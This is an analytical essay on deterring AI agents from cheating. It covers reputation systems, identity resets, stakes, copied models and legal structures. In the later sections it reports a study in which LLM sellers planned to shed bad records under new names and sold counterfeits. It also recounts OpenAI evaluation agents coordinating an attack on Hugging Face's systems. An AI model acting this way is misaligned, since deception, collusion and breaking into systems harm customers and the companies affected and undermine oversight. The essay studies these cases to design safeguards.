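Erasing an agent's memory can also weaken deterrence. An agent that gives no weight to anything after the erasure has a discount factor of 0. In the earlier example with 100 merchants and 150 agents, its honesty wage would be 5, the full amount it could steal, however many merchants joined the boycott. The threat of a boycott can still work if the controller decides how the agent behaves, because the controller remembers the last ban and expects to be in business next season.

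Merchants who keep boycotting an agent after it has been retrained may be turning away one that is now safe. But if they readmit any agent whose controller says it has been retrained, a controller can end a boycott just by making that claim. Merchants could ask for test results, but the tests have to cover the situation in which the agent cheated. Retraining makes a good record less informative too, because merchants can learn little about the new weights from twenty honest seasons under the old ones.

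### What a fresh start does to the honesty wage

An identity reset is the easiest of the three to quantify, because it fits the equations we already have. The example's figures stay the same: δ is 0.9, forced separation ends half of all working relationships each season, an agent earns 1 outside the trade, cheating brings him 5, and he finds work with probability 0.5 when he looks for it. The honesty wage was 4.10 without a boycott and 1.56 with one.

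Now suppose a cheat can return the next season under a new name at a *re-entry cost* of R, which includes everything he must pay or forgo before merchants treat him like an honest agent. The calculation below extends Greif's equations but does not come from any published source.

V is again the value of an honest agent's job, and U that of his prospects while he looks for work. A returning cheat's prospects are U − R, so

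V = W + 0.45V + 0.45U

U = 0.5V + 0.5(1 + 0.9U)

V = 5 + 0.9(U − R).

The second equation gives U = (V + 1)/1.1. Putting this into the third gives V = 32 − 4.95R, and therefore U = 30 − 4.5R. From the first equation, the honesty wage is

W = 0.55V − 0.45U = 4.10 − 0.6975R.

| Re-entry cost | Honesty wage | Prospects of an honest newcomer after paying the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.10 | 30.0 |
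| 1 | 3.40 | 24.5 |
| 1.6 | 2.98 | 21.2 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 2.01 | 13.5 |
| 3.64 | 1.56 | 10.0 |

If returning is free, merchants have to pay 4.10, the same as with no boycott. They can afford 3, so a re-entry cost of about 1.6 is enough to make trade possible. At a re-entry cost of about 3.64, the boycott is as strong as if nobody could change names. Raising the cost further has no effect, because a cheat would then rather stay out and earn 1 a season.

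Below 3.64, merchants gain nothing by punishing the old name more harshly. Even if they ban it for life and tell every port, the cheat has already dropped it, so he loses at most the price of a new one.

Merchants can make a returning cheat wait instead of charging him money. If they hire nobody whose name is less than two seasons old, he has to spend two seasons earning 1 elsewhere, and the honesty wage is 2.67. If they instead recognise one returning cheat in eight and shut him out for good, the wage is 2.98, which they can just afford.

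A cheat can start again more cheaply if it can fake a good record for its new name. On Ethereum, a blockchain that has had public registries for AI agents since January 2026, submitting a feedback record costs a median of $0.055, according to *AgentValve* (2026).

Honest newcomers have to pay too, because merchants cannot tell them from returning cheats. At a re-entry cost of 3.64, an honest newcomer's prospects are worth 10, the same as if he never joined the trade. Merchants who can afford a wage of 3 need a re-entry cost of only 1.6, which leaves an honest newcomer with prospects worth more than 20.

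### Why newcomers pay dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked whether a community can deter cheats without making honest newcomers suffer. They describe a woman who joined an online group for people with eating disorders and told false stories of illness and abuse. The members found her out and drove her away, but she turned up in other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse. A similar deception upset a group of about 400 parents of premature babies. Members then agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

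In their model, many players pair off at random each round. Two honest partners earn 1 each. If one player cheats an honest partner, the cheater gets 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. After each round, a share x of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Anyone can look up everything done under a given name, but a player can take a new name at any time for free.

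If names were permanent, players could trust every newcomer and cheat only those who had broken the rules in the previous round. When new names are free, a player can cheat, take a new name and be trusted again straight away.

Friedman and Resnick consider two ways of sparing newcomers from distrust. In the first, everyone would stop cooperating for good after a single offence, which is as brittle as the spreading punishment described earlier. In the second, players would distrust newcomers only in rounds that follow an offence by an established player. But in a large population, somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so players would still distrust newcomers nearly all the time.

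Newcomers can instead "pay their dues". They deal honestly with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. If a tenth of the players leaves each round and mistakes are rare, established players have to cheat newcomers 58.5% of the time. To see why, consider an established player who cheats now, gains 1 and comes back as a newcomer. He has a 90% chance of still being there next round. If players are collecting dues in that round, he loses 2 when he meets an established player, who now cheats him, and 1 when he meets another newcomer, whom he could otherwise have cheated. His expected loss is

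0.9 × 0.585 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1,

which just cancels his gain.

An honest newcomer loses an average of 1.05 in his first round, slightly more than he would earn from one honest dealing. Later he gets about half of this back by cheating other newcomers. The dues lower the average payoff per round from 1 to

1 − x/(2 − x),

or about 0.95 when a tenth of the players leaves each round. When a fifth leaves, it is 0.89, so dues are a heavier burden on a community with many newcomers.

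Established players must always have better prospects than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again as newcomers. Taking from newcomers and giving to established players is the least wasteful way to create this gap. Starting newcomers on small deals is more wasteful, because it gives up some profit without passing it to anyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in large populations where players occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement does noticeably better than taking from newcomers.

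Real communities have many versions of dues. A seller on eBay may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. When strangers trade Magic cards by post, the one without a reputation has to send his card first and hope the other sends one back.

### Entry fees and names that cannot be replaced

An entry fee deters cheating without requiring members to cheat newcomers. If the community shares the fees among its members, a typical member eventually recovers the fee. But someone who expects to stay only briefly does not, and others may stay just to collect their share. If the organiser keeps the fees, the fee excludes people for whom membership isn't worth the price.

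Setting one fee for rich and poor is also hard. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a tenth of the players leaves each round, and a rich player minds losing money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. Their figures imply that the fee would have to be about 111 to stop the rich player from cheating and buying a new name. A poor player can expect to gain only about 10 from membership, so he stays out. A fee for registering software agents could similarly exclude hobbyists while being trivial for a large firm.

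Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym in each community. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity, then issues and certifies the pseudonym. People can still use other names, but nobody trusts those names. A cheat therefore cannot come back as a trusted newcomer, so the community can trust real newcomers from the start.

The intermediary can certify a pseudonym without knowing whose it is. Friedman and Resnick explain this with an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes the pseudonym on a letter, seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. The applicant then takes out the letter, which carries a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. A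 cryptographic method called a *blind signature* does the same with electronic messages.

A cheat may get around this method by persuading a friend to apply for him, and the intermediary may guess who is behind a pseudonym if it appears right after an application. The organisers also have to decide which activities one pseudonym covers. If it covers every online auction, a cheat has fewer places to start again, but other people can link purchases that an honest buyer would rather keep separate. For software agents, the certificate would have to belong to the controller, because a new agent is so easy to create.

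### Building a reputation to cash it in

Friedman and Resnick assume that a player always gains the same amount by cheating. In practice, principals entrust more to agents with better reputations, so those agents can steal more. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists building a reputation and then exploiting it, perhaps repeatedly, as a separate form of attack.

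*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can start again. The agent's reputation is described by two numbers between 0 and 1. The *level* is how good its ratings are, and the *maturity* is how much evidence supports them. Demand for the agent's services, v, rises with both and is zero if either is zero. In the paper's numerical examples, v is the square root of the product of level and maturity. For an agent with a level of 0.9, demand is 0.3 if its maturity is 0.1 and 0.9 if its maturity is 0.9.

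In each period the agent chooses between two actions.

- It can work honestly for a fee of 6% of v. It also decides how good a service to provide, and better service costs more now but improves later ratings.
- It can cash in by taking 70% of v. It then moves to a penalised state. If it takes a new name, it pays a reset cost of 0.05 and starts again with a level and maturity of 0.01 each. If it keeps the old name, its ratings fall but its track record remains.

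The choice is easiest to follow when reputations change so slowly that we can treat them as fixed. With a discount factor of 0.9, a fee of 0.06v in every period is worth 0.6v today. Cashing in brings 0.7v at once, minus the reset cost of 0.05, plus about 0.0054 for later work under the new name. It therefore pays if

0.7v − 0.0446 > 0.6v,

which is true when v is above about 0.446. The table applies this formula to four agents.

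| Demand, v | Value of staying honest | Value of cashing in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.095 |
| 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| 0.6 | 0.360 | 0.375 |
| 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.655 |

A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but here it raises the amount the agent can take by even more. Each extra unit of demand adds 0.6 to the value of honest work and 0.7 to the proceeds of cheating. As a result, the most trusted agents cheat, while agents with little business stay honest.

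For a slightly more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.95, the future fees are worth 1.2v, and a better reputation makes honesty more attractive. The effect reverses at a discount factor of about 0.914. In general, when there is no stake and reputations change very slowly, temptation grows with reputation if the share the agent can take exceeds the fee rate divided by 1 minus the discount factor.

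Gatta and colleagues assume that every agent that loses its name for cheating pays the reset cost, even though the new name is worth much less than that to the agent. If the agent could take the money and leave for good, it would gain 0.7v and give up 0.6v, so it would cheat at any level of demand. Making names impossible to replace would not prevent this, because an agent that leaves for good has no use for a new name. Clients could instead limit how much the agent holds at any time, for example by paying in instalments. If it could take only half of v, it would do better to stay honest.

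A controller can also profit from a trusted name less visibly, by running a cheaper model under it. Suppose new ratings have a weight of 10% in each period, and the service gets worse, so that the ratings it earns drop from 0.9 to 0.5. Under the updating rule, the agent's level is still about 0.74 five periods later, and in the meantime clients are paying for the old service while getting the worse one.

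The researchers also used a computer to solve the full model, in which reputations change over time. When new information has a weight of only 0.1% per period, the boundary between honesty and cheating is almost the same as in the simple formula. As the weight rises to 10% and then 20%, the two boundaries move apart, and in some cases temptation no longer grows with reputation.

In these calculations, an agent generally gains from cheating in fewer situations if it has to take a new name than if it can keep the old one. A cheat that keeps its name loses only part of its rating and none of its track record, so the old name is usually worth more than a new one. An agent that can choose will use whichever name is worth more, so new names still weaken a full boycott, which makes the old name worthless but doesn't apply to a new one.

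All these results come from a model, not market data, and Gatta and colleagues chose the 70%, the 6% and the reset cost as illustrative values. They also assume that ratings follow the quality of the service without error and that cheating always moves the agent to the penalised state. If some cheating went unnoticed, cashing in would be more attractive than in their model.

### What a stake changes

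A *stake* is money an agent deposits in advance and forfeits if it cheats. Gatta and colleagues set it as a share of v, so it grows with the amount that clients entrust to the agent. Suppose the stake is 10% and locking it up costs the agent 3% of the deposit per period. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reputation that hardly changes, honest work is then worth 0.57v, while cashing in brings about 0.6v − 0.045. Cheating would pay only if v were above 1.5, but v cannot exceed 1. A stake of 10% therefore deters every agent that has to pay the reset cost. Deterring an agent that means to leave for good takes about 14%, by the same arithmetic.

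The stake can be this small because the agent also cares about its future fees. An agent that cared only about the current period would need a stake of about 61%.

Stakes also make honest work less profitable. At a discount factor of 0.95 and a lock-up cost of 7.5% per period, keeping 100 on deposit forever costs an agent 150 in present value, which is more than it would lose by forfeiting the deposit. In that case, a larger stake lowers the value of honesty faster than the value of cheating, and an agent with a lot of business may be more tempted to cheat. Gatta and colleagues prove that, when reputations hardly change, this never makes an honest agent cheat as long as the lock-up cost rate is below the fee rate. They leave open what happens when the lock-up cost rate is higher.

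Larger stakes can also lower the quality of service. An honest agent that has to deposit more earns less from each additional client, so it has less reason to work for better ratings. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that deters cheating. Paying interest on the deposit would also reduce the burden on honest agents.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested deposits in a simulated market where copies of GPT-4o were both the buyers and the sellers. A seller earned 4 for a good product described honestly and 6 for a poor one passed off as good. In a market with ratings but no deposits, the researchers asked sellers about their plans. When a question offered the chance to drop a bad record and return under a new name, 63.4% of the answers showed an intention to do so. Because the researchers had suggested the idea, this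 figure does not show how often sellers would think of it themselves.

In another version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with a deposit of 8, and buyers could pay 1 to challenge the claim. A cheating seller that lost a challenge ended up 2 worse off than if it had sold nothing. Counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, and both buyers and sellers earned more. Since the loss comes at once, it can deter even a seller that plans to disappear. But with these figures, cheating on a claim backed by a deposit earns more than honesty if buyers challenge fewer than a quarter of such sales.

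The size of this effect is uncertain. In a later set of runs, sellers were under financial pressure and could message each other. Markets without deposits averaged 7.4 to 9.8 counterfeit sales in these runs, fewer than the market with deposits in the first comparison. When the pressure came from a price war, deposits made little difference, with an average of 8.0 counterfeit sales with deposits and 9.8 without. Each condition had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs.

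## When one agent runs as many copies

Arbel and colleagues point out that AI agents can copy, split, merge and vanish. A controller can start new agents without waiting for a ban, and it can run a thousand instances of one model at once, each working for a different merchant under its own name. If one instance steals, the other merchants have to decide whom to stop hiring, and they may not be able to tell which instance did it.

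### Refusing the instance, the model or the controller

Suppose a controller runs 100 instances, one per merchant, and earns a premium of 10 a year from each merchant. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future premiums are worth 90 per merchant, or 9,000 in total. One instance then steals 60.

| Whom the merchants refuse | What the controller loses | Who else is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The instance that stole | Almost nothing, because it can start another copy | Nobody |
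| Every instance of the model | Up to 9,000, but much less if it can switch to another model | Well-served merchants, and other controllers who use the model |
| The controller | 9,000 | The 99 merchants it served honestly |

Refusing only the instance doesn't deter the controller. It can still prevent further theft if the cause was in that instance's memory.

Refusing the controller is a far stronger threat, and would deter a single theft even if the merchants caught only one in 150. But if replacing an agent costs a merchant 5, the 99 merchants who weren't robbed would together pay 495 to punish a theft of 60. Each would be better off leaving the punishment to the others.

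Refusing to deal with the model also hurts controllers who did nothing wrong, much as London's seizures hurt Florentines who owed nothing. It does put pressure on the developer, who can change the weights. But if a controller ordered the theft, the developer may be unable to prevent it, and honest controllers lose business while the dishonest one moves to another model.

Mistakes also matter more when one controller answers for many instances. If merchants wrongly flag each honest instance in 5% of seasons, independently of the others, an honest controller with 100 instances has a 99.4% chance of at least one flag each season. The merchants could punish the controller only after flagging 15 instances in a season, which would happen to an honest controller about once in 7,400 seasons. If merchants catch 60% of thefts, a controller that robbed all 100 merchants would almost certainly exceed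 that number, but one that robbed only five would gain 300 and have less than a 1% chance of reaching it. Merchants therefore still need a smaller penalty for isolated thefts, such as making the controller pay compensation.

### Judging the other copies by one error

A merchant who hears that an agent has robbed someone else usually learns little about her own agent, but she may learn a great deal if both are instances of the same model.

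Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a flaw. A flawed model makes a serious error in 5% of its tasks, and a sound one in 0.1%. If 10,000 such models each did a first task, the 1,000 flawed ones would make about 50 serious errors and the 9,000 sound ones about 9. A model that makes a serious error on its first task therefore has a 50/59, or about 85%, chance of being flawed.

The risk of an error in the next task rises from 0.6% to about 4.3%, whichever instance does the work. If an error costs a merchant 60, her expected loss per task goes from 0.35 to 2.55. She should switch to an agent without this risk if that agent costs less than 2.55 extra per task.

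When one copy of an agent cheats, merchants who lost nothing have a selfish reason to join a boycott, because their own copies may have the same flaw. In Greif's model, merchants avoid a known cheat because they expect others to avoid him too, but here a merchant would avoid the agent even if nobody else did. The developer can therefore lose many customers over a single report, so it has more reason to pay the victim to keep quiet.

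The number of tasks behind a report matters as much as the error itself. If the model made one error in 79 tasks, the 78 successes offset the error, and the chance of a flaw is back to about 10%. After one error in 1,000 tasks, a flaw of this size is practically ruled out. A popular model will produce some errors however good it is, so merchants who hear only about the errors will come to distrust every widely used model.

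The calculation also assumes that the model caused the error, but a merchant's instructions, a faulty tool or a dishonest customer could have caused it instead. If one merchant in five has a setup that gives any model a 5% error rate, the sound models in the imagined 10,000 tasks make about 97 errors instead of 9. The chance that a model that made one error is flawed then falls from 85% to 34%.

Merchants can separate these causes by repeating the task with other copies. If the error disappears when they remove one instruction, they have no reason to distrust instances that never received it. If it recurs under several different setups, they should suspect the model. Such tests are much easier with copies than with human agents, because 78 instances can do the 78 tasks at the same time. But successes are weak evidence unless the instances face the conditions under which the error occurred.

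### Cheating everyone at once

A controller's instances can rob all 100 merchants in the same hour, before any merchant can warn the others. Economists have studied a similar problem among companies that could collude to keep prices high. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, asked when competing in more than one market makes collusion easier. If the markets are identical, it generally makes no difference. A company that expects cheating to end its partners' cooperation everywhere will cheat in every market if it cheats at all, so its gain from cheating grows with the number of markets as fast as its loss.

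A controller with 100 similar merchants is in the same position as the agent in the first section who served ten. At a discount factor of 0.85, it gains 6,000 by cheating them all and loses future premiums worth only 5,667. The merchants' agreement to punish together deters it from cheating only one of them, because it would gain 60 and lose the same 5,667. A controller that decides to cheat therefore has reason to cheat many merchants at once.

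Linking helps when principals differ in how large a loss they can threaten. In the first section's table, a merchant who ships every year could threaten a loss of 90, and one who ships every second year only 42.6. If the agent can steal 60 from each, it would rob only the second. If both refuse to deal with an agent who robs either of them, the agent would gain 120 by robbing both but lose 132.6, so it stays honest with both. The frequent shipper can threaten a larger loss than she needs to protect herself, and the excess covers the other merchant's shortfall.

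It may also help if the controller values each extra unit of profit less than the last. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* shows that contact across markets then always makes collusion easier, even if the markets are identical. It explains that taxes, managers' pay and difficulties in raising money can make companies value profit this way. For such a controller, the hundredth stolen 60 is worth less than the first, and losing its last customer hurts more than losing one of many.

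A boycott still punishes an agent that cheats all its merchants at once, because merchants it has not yet served also refuse to hire it. Suppose a controller serves ten merchants at a time, and the discount factor is 0.9. It robs all ten, gaining 600, and they all dismiss it. If ten other merchants who haven't heard the news hire it a year later, it has lost one year's premiums, worth 90. If nobody hires it again, it has lost 900.

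Merchants can also stagger their shipments to limit how much a controller can steal before they hear about it. Suppose 100 merchants ship once a year in ten groups of ten, and news of any theft spreads before the next group ships. A controller that cheats then gains at most 600 but loses the future business of all 100 merchants. By this arithmetic, it stays honest with a discount factor as low as about 0.38, compared with 0.86 when all the merchants ship together. But the gaps between groups have to be long enough for merchants to discover a theft, which may take weeks even if software commits it in a minute.

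### More agents than there is work for

Easy copying also increases the number of agents looking for work. The earlier example had 150 agents for 100 merchants, and the table below uses the same equations with more agents. These figures extend Greif's model and do not come from any published source.

| Agents for 100 merchants | Chance that an honest agent finds work each season | Honesty wage, bilateral punishment | Honesty wage, collective boycott | Saving from the boycott |
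|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 4.10 | 1.56 | 2.54 |
| 300 | 20% | 3.56 | 1.91 | 1.65 |
| 1,050 | 5% | 3.29 | 2.58 | 0.71 |
| 10,050 | 0.5% | 3.21 | 3.11 | 0.10 |

As the number of agents grows, both wages approach 3.20 and the advantage of a boycott disappears. A boycott deters cheating because a cheat loses future jobs, but when thousands of agents are looking for work, an honest agent who loses its merchant is unlikely to find another either. A clean record is worth 3.64 to an agent looking for work when there are 150 agents, 1.38 when there are 1,050, and 0.19 when there are 10,050.

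Bilateral punishment becomes stronger for the same reason. But merchants in the example can afford at most 3, so they need a boycott to hire anyone, and with more than about 4,100 agents even a boycott is not enough.

The limit of 3.20 depends on what an agent can earn elsewhere. If an idle instance earns nothing instead of 1, the limit falls to 2.75, and merchants facing a large enough supply of agents could hire without a boycott. But this requires that someone loses when an agent is idle. If a single controller owns all the copies and keeps the merchant's business by replacing a dismissed copy with another, the controller loses nothing. The calculation applies to agents with separate owners, so merchants using it should count controllers rather than copies.

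Competition among unemployed agents cannot push the wage below the honesty wage, because an agent paid less would steal. If nobody could cheat, competition would push the wage down to what these agents could earn elsewhere.

### Copied minds that answer for one another

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, which are computer programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do the same work. He predicts that if anyone can make more copies whenever wages exceed the cost of running them, the copies' wages could fall until they barely cover that cost. An emulation paid that little would have no wage premium to lose if it were dismissed.

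Shulman's essay suggests another basis for trust. An employer could save an emulation's state and test copies of it in staged situations. Every copy made from that state starts with the same motives, so the results would apply to all of them. Experience might later change a copy's loyalties, but the employer could delete it after a short time and start a fresh one.

This works only if the copies agree to be deleted. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group whose members would sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, and argues that competition would favour such groups because they could work more productively. Deleting or dismissing one member would not deter such a group, so principals would have to threaten something all its members care about, such as the group's future work.

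In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson calls all the emulations descended from one person a clan, according to *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a review on Computational Complexity. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, quotes a passage saying that a clan would make sense as "a unit of reputation and governance". This comes close to collective responsibility, since if one copy stole, principals would expect less of the others.

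Clan members may be able to predict each other's behavior better than the citizens of Florence could, because they began with the same mind, but this does not make them better at policing each other. If the person a clan was copied from was willing to steal and cover it up, many of its members may be too, including those who are supposed to investigate.

Punishing some copies is also harder to justify than punishing others. A copy made after a theft remembers committing it, while one made earlier may have spent years doing honest work elsewhere. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy. He points out that the question concerned a person's later copies, not copies that branched from a common ancestor.

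Hanson disagrees with Shulman about how far this kind of unity would go. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that keeping values identical is difficult, because copies that adapt to different jobs cannot easily be merged again. He thinks ordinary property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same gains. Before copying itself, an emulation could also agree to the terms of its copies' lives, such as ending a copy's life when it can no longer pay for itself.

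The same method could establish liability within a clan. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that its copies will share the cost of any theft by one of them. With 100 copies, a theft of 60 would cost each of them 0.6. Neither Shulman's essay nor Hanson's reply proposes this, and someone outside the clan would still have to decide whether a theft took place. In *Rules*, the chapter on law in *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects competition among emulations to favour cheats where enforcement is weak.

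Shulman calls his essay a very brief sketch, and both writers discuss minds that do not exist. Their arguments about what copies would accept depend on emulations having human motives. These arguments apply less directly to current software agents, whose controllers keep the earnings and decide which copies to run.

### When principals depend on a few models

Hanson expects that emulations doing the same kind of work would often be copies of one intensively trained emulation. A clan of copies that cheats would then be hard to boycott, because an entire occupation might depend on it. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, also on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that firms and cities would watch for nepotism within clans and avoid relying too heavily on any one of them.

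Principals who rely on a few AI models could face the same difficulty. There may be millions of instances for hire, but if they all run on three models, a merchant who refuses one model has only two left. The controllers of those two can make more copies, but more copies don't help if neither model can do the job.

We can work out how much theft a merchant would tolerate before leaving. In the earlier example, she makes 6.44 in a season if her agent is honest, nothing if it steals and 5 if she trades alone. We assume that the model she uses steals in a certain share of seasons, that any other model she could use is honest, and that δ is 0.9.

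| Her best alternative | Share of seasons with theft before she leaves |
|---|---|
| An equally good model, after paying 1 once to switch | 1.6% |
| A model that earns her 0.5 less each season | 7.8% |
| Trading alone | 22% |

If a merchant's only alternative is to trade alone, a developer or controller can let the model steal in a fifth of seasons without losing her business. She may threaten to leave after the first theft, but leaving would make her worse off, so nobody has reason to believe her. The other merchants are in the same position, and a joint boycott would not give them another model.

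A merchant's threat to drop a model is more believable if it covers only the tasks for which she has a good substitute. For example, she might move her bookkeeping to another model and keep using the first one for sales. She can also give a second model some work before anything goes wrong, which makes it easier to switch later. But if the second model is worse, she bears that loss every season, while other merchants share the benefit of a threat that keeps the first model honest.

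### Which level OpenAI acted on after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated with each other, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that were in contact while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined.

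Such a high share suggests a common cause, but the 533 decisions were not independent evidence about the weights, because the agents read each other's messages. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never made contact, so we don't know what they would have done. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes some agents that saw what the others were doing and refused to join.

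Most of the activity came from an internal research model that only a few OpenAI employees used, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company first acted against the running instances and then against the research model.

| Level | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Instances | Stopped the evaluation and, on July 20, blocked it from running again |
| Model | Reported by July 23 that it had shut down everything running on the research model's family and locked the weights, then found and shut down another version on July 29 |
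| Training | Stopped training the research model and others derived from it on July 25 |

OpenAI both developed and ran these agents, so it did not have to identify a separate controller, and one drawback of stopping them was the delay to its own research. Stopping only the evaluation would have left the same weights available for other work. OpenAI found an additional version on July 29, so even a developer may need time to locate every copy.

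In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newer models for two weeks, only partly in response to the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the pause to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

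GPT-5.6 models were already available to customers, and according to the technical report, the incident did not affect the availability of OpenAI's products. One explanation is that the agents in the evaluation ran with fewer safeguards than customers' agents do. In a test after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, which would justify treating the evaluation setup as a large part of the cause. But withdrawing a widely used model would also have harmed OpenAI and its customers far more than shutting down one that only a few employees used. Both were reasons to keep GPT-5.6 in service, so we can't tell from the decision whether OpenAI would have withdrawn it if the setup had made no difference.

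## Tying sanctions to something that lasts

OpenAI could shut down its research model because it held the weights, but a merchant who hires somebody else's agent cannot shut that agent down. She can refuse to hire it again, but its controller can easily rename it or start another copy. A sanction therefore has to affect something that the controller cannot easily replace.

| Sanction attached to | Possible loss | Who decides | How a cheat avoids it | How it can hit the wrong party |
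|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deposit | The sum deposited | Whoever holds the money or judges the dispute | Steals more than the deposit | A false report costs an honest agent its money |
| A verified controller | Future business under all its names | Principals, or a record-keeper they trust | Registers in someone else's name | A thief uses an honest controller's credentials |
| A developer | Customers, damages and the cost of repairs | Customers, courts or regulators | Uses a model that anyone can download | The developer pays for a theft that a controller ordered |
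| An insurer | Money paid to victims, which it recovers by charging the controller more | The insurer | Moves to an insurer that hasn't heard | Careful controllers pay for careless ones |
| A legal entity | The company's assets and its right to trade | A court or registrar | Empties the company and founds another | Its other creditors find nothing left |

A deposit can work even if nobody knows who the controller is. Suppose the controller in the previous section, which earned a premium of 10 a year from each of 100 merchants, could steal 60 from each before disappearing. If deposits were the only deterrent, they would have to total 6,000. If locking up money costs 3% a year, the controller would spend 180 of its 1,000 in yearly premiums on the deposits. If the merchants knew who the controller was and could exclude it permanently, stealing would lose it future premiums worth 9,000, so they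 would need no deposit.

Verifying a controller means checking its identity once and linking every agent it runs to the result. This fails, as a certified pseudonym does, if someone with a clean record will lend his name. In the earlier example with 100 merchants and 150 agents, trade required re-entry to cost at least about 1.6, so identity checks achieve little if a front man charges less than that.

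Developers are easier to find than most controllers, and they can change a model's weights, which may protect every merchant who uses it. But if a developer has to pay for every theft, controllers have less reason to supervise their agents. A developer also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

An insurer can pay the victim at once and then charge the controller more for its cover. At a discount factor of 0.9, an increase of about 6.7 a year, starting next year, has a present value of 60 and so deters a theft of 60. If the controller can switch after one year to an insurer that doesn't know about the claim, the increase has to be about 67. Insurers therefore have to share news of claims, as merchants have to share news of cheats, though there are fewer insurers to inform.

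### Why finding the human may not be enough

Arbel and colleagues have designed a type of company for AI agents, which can own property and therefore lose it. They want it to solve two identification problems. The thin problem is tying an AI's act to a human. The thick problem is telling AI agents apart, so that a penalty reaches the one whose goals led to the harm.

Arbel and colleagues use the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage to show why the law needs to hold both companies and employees liable. Wal-Mart should pay if a manager ordered the killings or could easily have prevented them. But often only the employee knows what he is planning, and punishing the company alone would give him no reason to stop. They expect the same difficulty with capable AI agents, because a controller who had to check every decision would gain little by delegating.

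They use twins, Anna and Betty, to show what happens when a penalty reaches the wrong agent. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about her, no penalty will restrain Betty. If each twin is equally happy when the other succeeds, punishing one deters neither, and the law has to punish both. Copies of a model could resemble the twins in either case, since a copy may want to complete a task itself or may be content if any copy completes it.

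### How an algorithmic corporation would work

An *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AIs run. Suppose a controller sets one up to sell cloth for merchants.

1. The controller registers the company and discloses who owns it. A change of owner takes effect only when it appears in a public record.
2. The company can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. It owns the money and computing power that its agents use.
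3. An AI manager receives a private key, a secret code for signing messages. A public registry lists the matching public key, which lets anyone check the signatures.
4. The manager gives other agents tokens with limited powers. One instance may only look up prices, while another may sell cloth worth up to 200.
5. Anyone who deals with an instance checks its signature and whether its token covers the deal. They don't need to know which model it runs on, or whether it is the instance they dealt with yesterday.
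6. If an instance sells a merchant's cloth for 150 and reports 90, an investigator can trace its token to the company and its owners. The company cannot argue that the instance exceeded its orders, because the law treats everything done with its credentials as the company's own act.
7. The merchant sues the company, and the court orders it to pay from its assets.

These signatures show which company sold the cloth, but the merchant still has to discover that the price was false. She can do so if the buyer shows her the signed record of the sale.

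Arbel and colleagues think that this arrangement will also solve the thick problem, without anyone deciding where one AI agent ends and another begins. An AI needs computing power to achieve anything, and here the company owns it. A manager that gives wide powers to an agent with different goals may lose the company's resources, so it has reason to share control only with agents that share its goals. Managers that choose badly will run out of money. The surviving companies should behave like single agents with consistent goals, and fines should deter them.

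This part of the argument is less convincing than the part about tracing owners. Competition removes companies that lose money, but a company that steals without getting caught can prosper. Its instances may also cooperate perfectly because they all agree to steal. The threat of losing assets does not deter a manager that gives no weight to anything after its next memory erasure, but an identified owner may still care about the company's losses, whatever goals its AIs have.

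### Who would have to register

Arbel and colleagues expect that it won't be enough for merchants to refuse voluntarily to deal with unregistered agents. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it. Agents can present false credentials, buyers of illegal goods prefer sellers whom nobody can trace, and some businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with. The proposed law would therefore require agents to register and businesses to check their credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. This resembles the rule that a merchant who hires a known cheat loses her good standing, except that a court enforces it.

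Owners would give up some privacy. Arbel and colleagues compare the credential to a payment card: a shop can check the card, while the bank keeps the record linking it to the cardholder. But they also want changes of ownership on a public record, where any shop could look them up. To reconcile these aims, the registry would have to give investigators more access than everyone else. Even then, sellers could link all the purchases under one company number.

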